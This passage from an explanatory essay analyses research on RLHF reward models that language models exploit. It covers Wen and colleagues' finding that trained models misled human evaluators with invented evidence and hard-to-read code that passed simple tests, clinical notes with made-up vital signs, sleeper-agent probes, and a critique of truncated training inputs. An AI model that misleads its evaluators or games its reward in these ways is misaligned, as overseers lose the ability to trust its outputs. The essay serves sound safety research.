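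The result depends on people preferring persuasive errors to correct answers. Suppose instead that labellers notice persuasive errors when they see two responses side by side, so that the faithful reward model's weights are 4, 2 and 1. Correctness then rises to 80%, but the false positive rate among evaluators who see one response at a time still rises from 50% to 63%. This happens because optimisation removes clumsy errors faster than persuasive ones, so the policy makes fewer errors but those that remain are harder to spot.

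Reward models and people share some preferences but not others. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' choices in their rewriting experiment with the majority vote of three people, and found disagreement in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, so a policy that exploited a reward model's preference for vague answers would often produce text that people dislike. For lists and similar structure, disagreement was only about 15%. Optimising for structure should therefore please people as well, although preferring a list is a mistake only when it is no better than the prose it replaces.

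Reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, but this is weak evidence of a shared error because people chose them only about half the time. General-purpose language models asked to compare the same responses chose the flattering one in roughly 75–85% of cases. A policy trained on their choices might therefore learn to flatter in a way that many users would find off-putting.

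Combining several reward models helps only with errors they do not share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes five ways in which policies exploited whole groups of reward models, because every model scored the same flawed outputs highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in training on school mathematics problems with a panel of language models as evaluators. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept increasing, as the policy learned reasoning templates that most of the panel endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. Reward models trained on the same labellers' judgements will all tend to reproduce those labellers' mistakes, and averaging their scores will not remove them.

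### The limits of held-out accuracy

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons cannot reveal the labellers' own errors. Even if every label were correct, high accuracy on such a test would not guarantee a good policy, because optimisation moves the policy towards responses that differ from those in the test.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case. Suppose the starting model gives a good response 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. A good response has a true value of 0, and the reward model scores it correctly. A bad response has a true value of −1, but the reward model scores it +1. Two responses drawn at random are usually both good, and the reward model correctly treats them as equal. It misranks a pair only when one is good and the other bad, which happens in 2% of pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. Yet as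 optimisation gets stronger, the share of bad responses rises to 36% at β = 4 and 97% at β = 8.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a general limit on the damage:

loss ≤ (β/2) × C × V

The loss is how much lower the trained policy scores, on true reward minus the KL penalty, than the policy that would result from optimising the true reward. V is the variance of the reward model's error on the responses used to test it. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio of a response's probability after optimisation to its probability in the test, across all policies trained on a blend of the learned and true rewards. In the example at β = 4, V is only 0.04 but C is about 36. A held-out test can show that V is small, but it gives little information about C, which can be enormous for responses that were rare in the test.

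The same paper shows the problem in a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. Before optimisation, it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The reward came from a judge, which was the same model instructed to reward agreement, and the researchers calculated the exponential reweighting exactly. At β = 4, the error rate was 37.7%. They then replaced the judge's scores with correct ones for answers sampled from the starting model. After 256 samples, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of the samples were correct answers and very few of the judge's mistakes turned up. The researchers built the bias into the judge, so the experiment measures how optimisation magnifies a bias, not how common such biases are.

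The other experiment used a less artificial reward. A small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a judge scored the notes for completeness, including whether they recorded vital signs. In one visit, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The model's note gave a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other exact readings, and the judge gave it full marks.

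The researchers had another model revise the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes from the starting model, then trained against the revised judge. The original completeness score rose from 0.83 to 0.88, but the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. Overall quality, rated by a stronger language model in place of physicians, fell from 0.65 to 0.56. When the eight notes came from a distribution closer to what optimisation would produce, the share with invented readings was 1.0%. There were only three training runs, and the 95% interval for the 19.8% figure is about 5% to 42%. The invented readings illustrate an error that people might share with the judge, since a reader without the transcript would have no reason to doubt them.

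Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to write. A much less accurate reward model with larger differences between rewards can raise the true reward faster. For this reason, in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. So a more accurate reward model may produce a worse policy within a fixed amount of training, even if the policy doesn't exploit its errors.

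Collecting more comparisons makes a reward model safer to optimise, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues analyse an idealised model of the problem in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and doubling the logarithm requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

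They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for both the labellers and the true reward. Smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and the best true reward that optimisation achieved grew roughly with the square root of ln M. The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the labels. Because the same model supplied the labels and graded the results, the experiment covers only modelling error.

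## An experiment on reading questions and programs

In work presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Wen and colleagues trained language models on two tasks where a computer can check the answer: questions about long texts, and programming problems. Evaluators spent a total of about 150 hours comparing the models' output before and after training.

### Intended and unintended sophistry

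Earlier experiments had produced models that mislead people or write bad code, but the researchers had steered the models towards this behaviour. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry. When Sharma and colleagues tested whether a model could mislead human judges, they told it to do so in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that learn from examples to write subtly vulnerable code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Denison and colleagues designed rewards that guided a model towards known kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery.

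Sophistry is unintended if the model becomes better at misleading people even though the prompts, training examples and rewards are all ordinary. Unreadable summaries with high ROUGE scores are also unintended, but they aren't sophistry because readers can see that they are bad.

The boundary is not sharp, because a researcher who chooses a training reward knowing that it is weak can expect a model to exploit it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that missing information in the training set-up may explain much of the result. They include a reply in which Wen and colleagues call intentionality a spectrum and say that they designed the flaws in the rewards but never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so.

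### Tasks and training rewards

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question had four options, and three to five readers with no time limit had established which one was right. Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The oracle reward was 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, regardless of the quality of the argument.

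The programming problems come from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a program in Python, and the oracle reward was 1 only if the program passed every test.

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues ran the training twice, with a different reward model each time. The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 examples of people judging an answer and its argument. Khan and colleagues had collected these judgements for an earlier study, in which the people judging had no time limit. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons made on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users submit a prompt, read responses from two models and vote for the better one.

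The researchers did not have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a reward by hand. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers imitated this habit by giving a program a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simpler if more of the starting model's programs could pass it. Because this reward was a proxy for human judgement but was not learned from human judgements, the programming experiment is RLHF only in a loose sense.

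The proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The oracle reward's correlation with their verdicts was only 0.49. A program that exploits the two-test reward should therefore often fool a person too.

Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than the chatbots people use in 2026. For the reading questions, Llama 2 first learned to imitate 531 answers with arguments. For programming, DeepSeek-Coder learned from the reference solutions to 2,148 problems. PPO then trained each model to increase its reward, using 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

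### Evaluators and their incentives

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers, and 20 students to judge the programs. After giving each person ten practice items, they kept 35 of the readers and 10 of the programmers, dropping people who agreed blindly with the model's arguments, wrote careless tests or submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's. The remaining readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programmers had experience with Python. Both groups were probably harder to fool than unscreened raters.

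Readers had three minutes to judge each answer. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could do little more than search it for the evidence an argument mentioned. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and no one judged the same question twice.

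Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an evaluator who was unsure about a wrong answer counted as having judged it correctly. This makes the false positive rate sensitive to small changes in confidence, because an argument can raise it by moving an evaluator from 50% to 75%.

A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers' pay also depended on their confidence:

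| Programmer's confidence in the verdict | Pay if correct | Pay if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

If a programmer's verdict has probability p of being correct, full confidence pays 1 + 8p dollars on average and 75% confidence pays 2 + 2p dollars. Full confidence pays more whenever p exceeds one in six, so a programmer who cared only about money would always have chosen it. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities.

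Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each dataset. On 200 of these, the models before and after training were both right or both wrong, with the two cases balanced. On the other 50, only one model was right. They then reweighted the judgements to reflect how often each situation occurred overall.

The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so a rise in the rate can't be due to the trained model making its mistakes on harder questions.

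The printed formulas for the evaluation error rate and the false positive rate use R-train, but the descriptions beside them make clear that they should use the human rating.

### Approval rose without correctness

Approval rose in all three set-ups, and so did both measures of evaluators' mistakes.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
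| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the model's arguments for its answers more persuasive but barely changed how often the answers were correct. Chandna and colleagues report that with the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points, from about 52% to about 50%. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the model's answers were little better than chance both before and after training.

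The published figures also make it possible to work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approval and the error rate both include the wrong outputs that evaluators approve. Adding the two rates and subtracting correctness removes the right outputs and leaves these wrong ones counted twice:

share of outputs wrong but approved = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

With the general reward model, the share of answers that were wrong but approved grew by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points. Approval grew by 9.4 points, so wrong answers account for almost all of the apparent improvement. If correctness on the programs stayed exactly level, wrong programs account for the whole rise in approval there. If correctness also stayed level with the task-specific reward model, the share of answers that were wrong but approved grew by 10.8 points. Approval rose by only 6.0 points,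 so evaluators must have approved fewer right answers than before.

The task-specific reward model also produced the highest evaluator error rate, 58.5%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. If about half the answers were right, this means evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. Assuming one independent judgement per output, the 95% interval is roughly 11 to 38 points for the 24.1-point rise with the task-specific reward model, and roughly 5 to 32 points for the 18.3-point rise on programs. The two experiments on reading questions used the same starting model, but its false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other, so the rate evidently varies by several points with the questions and the people judging them.

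After the model's training, readers more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence, while programmers more often approved wrong programs with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs. The researchers present the confidence results as preliminary. The incentives are another reason for caution, because readers' pay did not depend on their confidence and programmers' pay rewarded overconfidence.

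A few gullible evaluators could have produced the overall result, so Wen and colleagues also compared each person's error rate before and after the model's training. It rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% with the programming reward. Paired t-tests, which test whether the average change per person differs from zero, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from only ten people and its p-value is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

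The programmers tried at least as hard to check the model's programs after it was trained as before. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The evidence is weaker for the reading questions. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, so the time limit would have hidden any difference in how long they wanted to spend.

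None of these checks can show that the reward's errors caused the change, so Wen and colleagues also trained the same models on the oracle reward.

### How wrong answers became persuasive

Wen and colleagues compared the outputs with evaluators' written explanations to see why people accepted the outputs. They describe individual cases of misleading arguments that persuaded people, but they did not count how common each kind was.

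One kind of argument uses evidence that the model has invented or taken out of context. One question was about what redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read, would achieve. The right answer was that it could improve publications overall, but both models chose the option that publishers would receive more money. The starting model gave general reasoning for this choice. Wen and colleagues report that the trained model fabricated statistics, including a calculation that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics.

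That calculation is real, however. Suber's *Open Access* opens its chapter on economics with nearly the same words as the model's first quotation. The chapter also discusses redirecting money between journals, so it is probably the passage the question was about. If so, an evaluator who searched the passage for the quotation would have found it. The quotation is still poor evidence, because a gain to the national economy is not a gain to publishers. The model's second quotation, an estimate of the effect on Australia's GDP, looks more like an invention. Suber does describe an Australian study, but it found instead that the benefits of open access to publicly funded research were 51 times the costs.

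Other arguments look logical but contain a false step. When asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, the trained model claimed that hybrid journals use "green" open access and full journals use "gold". It reasoned that authors can pay hybrid journals to make an article free. But green open access means depositing work in a repository, and gold means publishing it openly in a journal, so the payment has nothing to do with green access. The evaluator approved the answer with 75% confidence and remarked that the argument should have defined the two terms, which would have exposed the mistake.

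Wen and colleagues also found that the starting model often undermined its own wrong answers, while the trained model argued more consistently for its own. In one example, the models had to decide whether robots in a story felt protective or neutral towards humans, and both wrongly chose "neutral". The starting model cited the robots' programming to be kind and helpful, which the evaluator recognised as evidence against neutrality. The trained model quoted a passage about predictable, obedient machines, and the evaluator accepted it.

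Another example of consistency is harder to interpret. The question asked what an author thought of a study of librarians. In the printed figure, the trained model chose the option that the study showed librarians would not cancel subscriptions, but its argument listed the study's weaknesses. The evaluator agreed because the author had found the study too abstract, which was the other option. Either the figure mislabels the options or the evaluator was not persuaded of the model's answer.

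The programs misled people in a different way. One problem gives a list of 1s and −1s and asks whether the list can be rearranged so that a chosen stretch of it adds up to zero. This is possible when the stretch has an even length and the list contains enough of each number. The starting model sorted the list and then used a short function called "check", which looked only at the two ends of the stretch. The evaluator saw the mistake by reading the code and rejected the program. The trained model wrote nested loops with running totals and no separate function. The evaluator could not easily follow this code, relied on running tests, and approved the program when it passed them all. Yet it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%.

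Wen and colleagues measured this change across all the wrong programs. Those written after training had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. The two-test reward gives no credit for tangled code, so this was probably a side effect of training. The tangled code still affected the evaluators, who had to depend more on their own tests when they could not understand a program.

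In the reported cases, wrong programs from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote, usually three to five, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit human-written tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for handling simple inputs, and evaluators also tested simple inputs.

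The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. In a problem about shuffling cups, the starting model's code looked up an item in a list and then overwrote the next one, which crashes the program when the item it looked up is the last in the list. The evaluator spotted this at once. The trained model's code was also wrong, but it had no such obvious weakness and passed both of the evaluator's tests.

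### A detector that does not carry over

Methods that detect intended sophistry may fail on the unintended kind. MacDiarmid and colleagues had built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to catch sleeper agents. They recorded the activations when a model answered "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference as a direction along which to score its other outputs. The probe separated sleeper agents' good and bad behaviour almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one; guessing gives 50%.)

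Wen and colleagues replaced the fixed direction with a small neural network and tried many settings. Even with the best setting, the probe detected the RLHF-trained model's incorrect programs little better than chance. They conclude that sleeper agents are a poor benchmark for detecting unintended sophistry.

The result does not establish that the trained model's errors are undetectable, because the researchers tested only one family of probes. The two models may also differ in what a probe could detect. A sleeper agent has learned to switch to bad code when it sees a trigger, and the switch can leave a trace in its activations. A model that writes a wrong program because it cannot solve the problem may have no such switch.

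## The same models trained on an oracle reward

In a short appendix, Wen and colleagues use an oracle reward to test whether flaws in the original training reward made the models misleading, or whether reinforcement learning would have done so under any reward.

### Fewer misleading errors

The models now earned a reward only for choosing the right option or for writing a program that passed every APPS test. Evaluators judged the results on 160 questions randomly selected from the 250 in the main experiment.

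| | After training on the training reward | After training on the oracle reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Barely changed | Rose |
| Approval | Rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points | Rose slightly or fell |
| False positive rate | Rose by 18.3 to 24.1 points | Rose much less |
| Readers' confidence | More often certain that wrong answers were right | Often unsure |
| Programmers' confidence | More often 75% confident in wrong programs | More confident and better calibrated |

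Wen and colleagues conclude that the imperfect training reward causes the model to exploit human weaknesses, and that the oracle reward has fewer side effects. They also take the rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. Otherwise, a fault in the code could have explained why correctness stayed flat in the main experiment. (A working algorithm can still receive poor inputs, and Chandna and colleagues question whether the model saw enough of each passage to answer.)

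Both runs started from the same models and used the same kind of training, so reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise in false positives. The choice of reward changed how misleading the remaining errors were.

The size of the difference is less certain, because the discussion of the oracle results gives no percentages and the sample was small. The starting model probably got about 80 of the 160 questions wrong. If the oracle-trained model corrected ten of those, its false positive rate would be based on about 70 wrong outputs. The other trained model's rate would be based on about 100, so the difference between the two rates would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points, assuming one independent judgement per output. A difference on one task could therefore be due to chance, unless the oracle reward raised the false positive rate very little. Chance is a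 less likely explanation given the similar result on the other task.

### Why the reward changes wrong programs

The exponential reweighting formula helps explain the programming result. Under the oracle reward, every wrong program scores 0. Training makes wrong programs less common as a group, but for any given problem it does not favour one wrong program over another:

π_β(y | x, y is wrong) = π₀(y | x, y is wrong)

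The two-test reward, however, gives a wrong program the full score of 1 if it passes the two simplest tests. Suppose that 40% of the starting model's wrong programs do so. Evaluators, who also tend to try simple inputs, approve 55% of these programs and 15% of the other wrong ones. The false positive rate is then

0.40 × 55% + 0.60 × 15% = 31%

If training multiplies the odds of passing the two tests by four, 73% of the wrong programs will pass them, and the false positive rate will rise from 31% to 44%. Training on the oracle reward would leave the rate unchanged.

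These numbers are invented, but they show how a reward can make errors more misleading without scoring persuasiveness. A real model shares its parameters across problems, so learning to write better programs may also make its wrong programs closer to correct and harder to catch. That could explain some increase in false positives even under a good reward.

The improvement in programmers' calibration is harder to interpret. Evaluators are well calibrated if, for example, about 75% of the programs they rate as 75% likely to be correct are correct. Their calibration can improve because the programs improve, even if they are no better at judging each program. If they approve half of all programs, they are less overconfident when 45% are correct than when 35% are. Programmers' pay also rewarded overconfidence, which makes their ratings a poor guide to calibration.

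### Unconvincing explanations

In the published reading examples, the model's answer comes before its argument, so the argument could not affect the oracle reward. A correct answer supported by invented quotations received the same reward as one supported by real evidence. The reward models in the main experiment, by contrast, scored the argument together with the answer.

The two runs therefore differed both in how accurate the reward was and in whether a persuasive argument could earn more of it. A reward for always choosing the first option would be useless as a guide to the truth, but it would put no more pressure on the model to argue persuasively than the oracle reward does. If training on it also produced few false positives, the accuracy of the oracle reward could not explain why the oracle run produced so few.

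Wen and colleagues found that after oracle training, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and led readers to choose "unsure". Readers earned more for a correct verdict, so they had reason to give one even if they leaned only slightly towards an answer. Those who chose "unsure" therefore probably found almost nothing helpful in the explanation.

An unhelpful explanation can lower the false positive rate as much as a clear one, because "unsure" does not count as approval. The table compares the two kinds of explanation using invented numbers for 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones.

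| | Before training | Weaker explanations | Clearer explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rated "unsure" | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 40 | 25 | 55 |
| Right answers approved | 65 | 40 | 80 |
| Right answers rated "unsure" | 15 | 45 | 10 |
| Right answers rejected | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The false positive rate falls from 45% to 30% in both cases. Readers recognise more of the wrong answers when the explanations are clearer, but when the explanations are weaker they recognise fewer and also lose confidence in many of the right answers. If a model's explanations left every reader unsure, its false positive rate would be zero.

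The reported changes in approval suggest something like this happened. Evaluators normally approve right answers more often than wrong ones, so a rise in correctness should by itself raise approval. Where correctness rose but approval fell, evaluators must have approved a smaller share of the right answers, the wrong answers or both.

The reading experiment is reasonable evidence that removing the reward for persuasive arguments makes the model's errors less persuasive, but weak evidence that the model became more honest or easier to check. The programming experiment is better evidence that errors in the reward matter, because both rewards scored programs by running them and differed only in the tests they used.

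### Different questions and different amounts of training

The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and these questions can differ between the two runs. The oracle-trained model answered more questions correctly, and the ones it still got wrong were probably harder on average.

This could bias the result in either direction. Mistakes on hard questions may be difficult to spot, which would raise the false positive rate after training. But evaluators may already have missed many of the starting model's mistakes on the same questions, which would leave less room for an increase. Comparing only the questions that the starting model and both trained models got wrong would remove the problem, but would make the sample even smaller.

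The two rewards may also have changed the model by different amounts. Many more programs pass two simple tests than pass all of them, so the model would have earned the two-test reward more often early in training. If the oracle reward changed the model less, that might partly explain why that model's errors stayed less misleading. The appendix does not report how far either model moved from its starting point. Comparing the two models at the same KL divergence from that starting point would show whether this matters.

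### How reliable the APPS tests are

The oracle for the programming problems is imperfect, because a wrong program can pass all the tests. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) estimated how often this happens by manually checking one passing program from a 1-billion-parameter model for each of 50 APPS problems. Of these programs, 60% were wrong and another 10% were correct but too slow. With only 50 programs, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure is about 46% to 74%.

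Li and colleagues call this figure, the share of passing programs that are wrong, a false positive rate. The human evaluators' false positive rate is a different measure, the share of wrong programs that they approve.

The 60% figure probably overstates the problem for Wen and colleagues' models. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 programs for each problem, so a weak model had many chances to pass by luck. If 2 of the 10,000 programs are correct and 3 are wrong but happen to pass, 60% of the passing programs are wrong. If a stronger model wrote 3,000 correct programs and 300 wrong ones that passed, the share would be only about 9%. Chandna and colleagues found that the starting model in the programming experiment was 35% accurate, so it did not depend on thousands of attempts. It is not known how many of its passing programs were wrong.

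Weak tests would make the rise in correctness look larger than it was. If a fifth of passing programs are wrong both before and after training, an increase in measured correctness from 35% to 45% is an increase in true correctness from 28% to 36%. The share of wrong programs among those that pass could also grow during training. The measure of correctness would not detect this, because it uses the same kind of tests as the reward, with the same gaps.

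The evaluators' measured false positive rate also leaves out some of the most deceptive programs, which are wrong but pass the tests. If 60 of 100 programs fail the tests and evaluators approve 18 of those, the measured rate is 30%. If 8 of the 40 that pass are also wrong, and evaluators approve 6 of those, the true rate is 24 out of 68, or about 35%.

Evaluators are likely to approve such programs because they tend to miss the same faults as the tests do. Codeforces, a competition site that supplies many problems of this kind, shows only part of any test case longer than about 400 characters, so researchers who collect tests from the site miss many of the large inputs. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' pilot study also avoided large inputs.

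The tests can also reject correct programs. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), which used APPS to train models to repair their own programs, the first reference solution passes the hidden tests on 93.28% of the training problems. On the rest, either the reference solution is wrong or the tests and the program that runs them reject a correct answer. *Dr. Boot* also describes a problem whose hidden test is the same as an example in the prompt, so a program that handles only that example can earn full marks.

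Problems have 34 tests on average, but some have only one or two, and on those the two-test reward and the oracle reward are effectively the same. The programming experiment therefore compares a weak set of tests with a stronger one, and a perfect reward might have reduced misleading errors further.

Better tests are possible but take a lot of work to make. For their own dataset, Li and colleagues created new tests by altering existing inputs, and kept an input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also removed poorly tested problems. Together, these steps reduced the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. The final dataset had an average of 204 tests per problem, but 46% of passing programs were still wrong or too slow.

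*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still describes generating good tests as an unsolved problem. Its method creates ordinary and unusual inputs and checks the expected outputs against reference solutions. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) compares several ways of generating tests, using about 40 tests per problem for each. Models trained with the paper's own tests did best on new programming problems, which suggests that the choice of tests matters as well as the number. But the paper's method also used a different form of reward, so the tests may not explain the whole improvement.

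The oracle for the reading questions has limits too, because a model that guesses between the two options earns the reward half the time.

### Separating the two errors

The oracle reward removes evaluator error and modelling error together, so the experiment cannot show which of them made the original models misleading. Retraining the task-specific reward model on the same examples, with labels that record whether each answer was right, would help to separate them. The new labels would not contain the readers' mistakes, but the reward model could still make modelling errors, such as treating a confident tone as a sign of truth. If a policy trained against it misled people as often as the original models did, the readers' mistakes in the original labels would not be needed to explain the effect.

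A similar experiment for programs could base the reward on two randomly chosen tests. This reward would use as few tests as the original one, but would not copy the evaluators' preference for simple inputs. If training on it produced fewer misleading programs at the same level of correctness, that would suggest that the original reward caused problems by sharing this preference. If it produced just as many, having too few tests might be enough to cause the problem.

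## The dispute over missing information

Chandna and colleagues wanted to use AI feedback to repeat the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, but found that the training code had cut away most of each text. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and left the models with little to learn except how to sound convincing. They published their findings as a forum post, together with a reply from Wen and colleagues, and then as a blog post at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

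### What the models could see

Chandna and colleagues first saw signs of a problem when they ran the original code. Some of their trained models answered "A" about 98% of the time, and others answered "B" about as often. The starting model supplied with the code already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known. If A and B are right equally often, a model that always gives one letter is right about half the time. That may be why correctness in the original experiment fell from about 52% to about 50%.

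Chandna and colleagues suspected that the prompts had been cut too short. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the code kept only about 482. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, but that is still 8.5 times as many as the code kept. Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

To find out how much the cut mattered, they showed OpenAI's GPT-4o each full story, the shortened version, the question and the two options, and asked whether the shortened version was still enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

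The reward models received only the question, the options, and the policy's answer and argument. They had none of the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. The paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the people in Khan and colleagues' study, whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model, did not have the whole story either. But those people had other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations matched the story. A reward model without that help has less information than the people whose judgements it is trained to predict, which adds modelling error to any mistakes those people made.

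Chandna and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions these restrictions. This is slightly too strong for the reward model, because a table in the appendix lists its inputs and omits the story. But the text does not discuss the omission, and the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw the opening. A reader could therefore easily assume the list is abbreviated.

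On the programming task, the code allowed 384 tokens for the problem and 384 for the program. Chandna and colleagues report in their summary that this truncated about 35% of problems, but give the figure as about 30% in their detailed account. Problem statements often end with the required input and output formats. A program written without that information would usually fail every test and receive no reward, so the truncation probably lowered correctness more than it made programs deceptive.

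The limit on program length could have affected readability more directly. A program cut off by the limit fails, so training favours compact code and discourages helper functions, which use up tokens. This might explain part of the fall in readability after training. The critics did not test this explanation, and they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the programming result.

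### How accurate the policy could become

Suppose that a policy can work out a share s of the answers from the text it sees, and guesses between the two options on the rest. Its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

By GPT-4o's count, s is 11.4% for the training questions and 13.6% for the validation questions, which gives a maximum accuracy of about 56% or 57%. The starting model already answered about 52% of questions correctly, so training it to use the openings perfectly could have added only four or five percentage points.

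This ceiling is a rough estimate. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text settled the answer "unambiguously", so an opening that only made one option more likely counted as insufficient. GPT-4o also made mistakes even when given the full story, choosing the right option for 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. Chandna and colleagues report no human check of its answers about the shortened versions.

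The options themselves may contain clues. The right one might tend to be more specific, for example, or the wrong one might sound implausible even to someone who has not read the story. If the policy guesses correctly with probability g, the ceiling becomes

s + (1 − s)g

If s is 12%, guessing correctly 55% of the time would raise the ceiling to 60%, and guessing correctly 60% of the time would raise it to 65%.

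Wen and colleagues found that correctness rose when they trained the reading model on the oracle reward. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still have improved a little by learning to use the openings better and to pick up clues in the options, because the oracle reward depends on whether each choice is right. A five-point rise could also be luck, since it would be only eight more right answers on the 160 questions in that test. A rise to 65% or more would mean that the options contained strong clues or that GPT-4o had underestimated how useful the openings were.

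The oracle result is therefore compatible with the critique, because a policy that sees a tenth of each story can still improve a little. But if the rise was real, the cut stories can't fully explain why correctness stayed flat with both reward models in the main experiment, since the policy could still have improved.

### The repeated experiment

Chandna and colleagues first ran the experiment with the general reward model and roughly the original set-up. They reproduced the original pattern: the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they made three changes:

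- The policy and the reward model both received the full story.
- Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, replaced Llama 2, which could not have taken in the longer text.
- The policy reasoned before giving its answer, where the original had answered first and argued afterwards, and the reward model also received a new prompt.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy's answers were now split fairly evenly between A and B. By the formula above, a model that guesses correctly half the time when it doesn't know the answer would need to work out 44% of the answers to score 72%, but the shortened stories gave enough information to answer only about 12% of the questions.

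Part of the improvement during training may have come from the model learning to answer before it reached the token limit. The accuracy curve for this run rises from 36% to 70%, and a score as low as 36% on questions with two options suggests that many early responses contained no answer. Chandna and colleagues report that the reasoning sometimes reached the limit before the model had answered, especially early in training. Learning to answer in time can't account for a final accuracy of 72%, but it makes the size of the gain harder to interpret.

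Besides changing the order of reasoning and answer, the new prompts describe a fact checker that marks each quotation according to whether it matches the story. They instruct the reward model to distrust unmatched quotations and to give high scores only to responses in which both the answer and the argument are correct. The policy's prompt states that unmatched quotations will lower its score. These changes are sensible, but they discourage the invented evidence that Wen and colleagues had reported, so access to the full story was not the only reason to expect more honest arguments.

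### An ablation with two possible causes

To isolate the effect of the story, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes one change and keeps the others. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld the story from the reward model.

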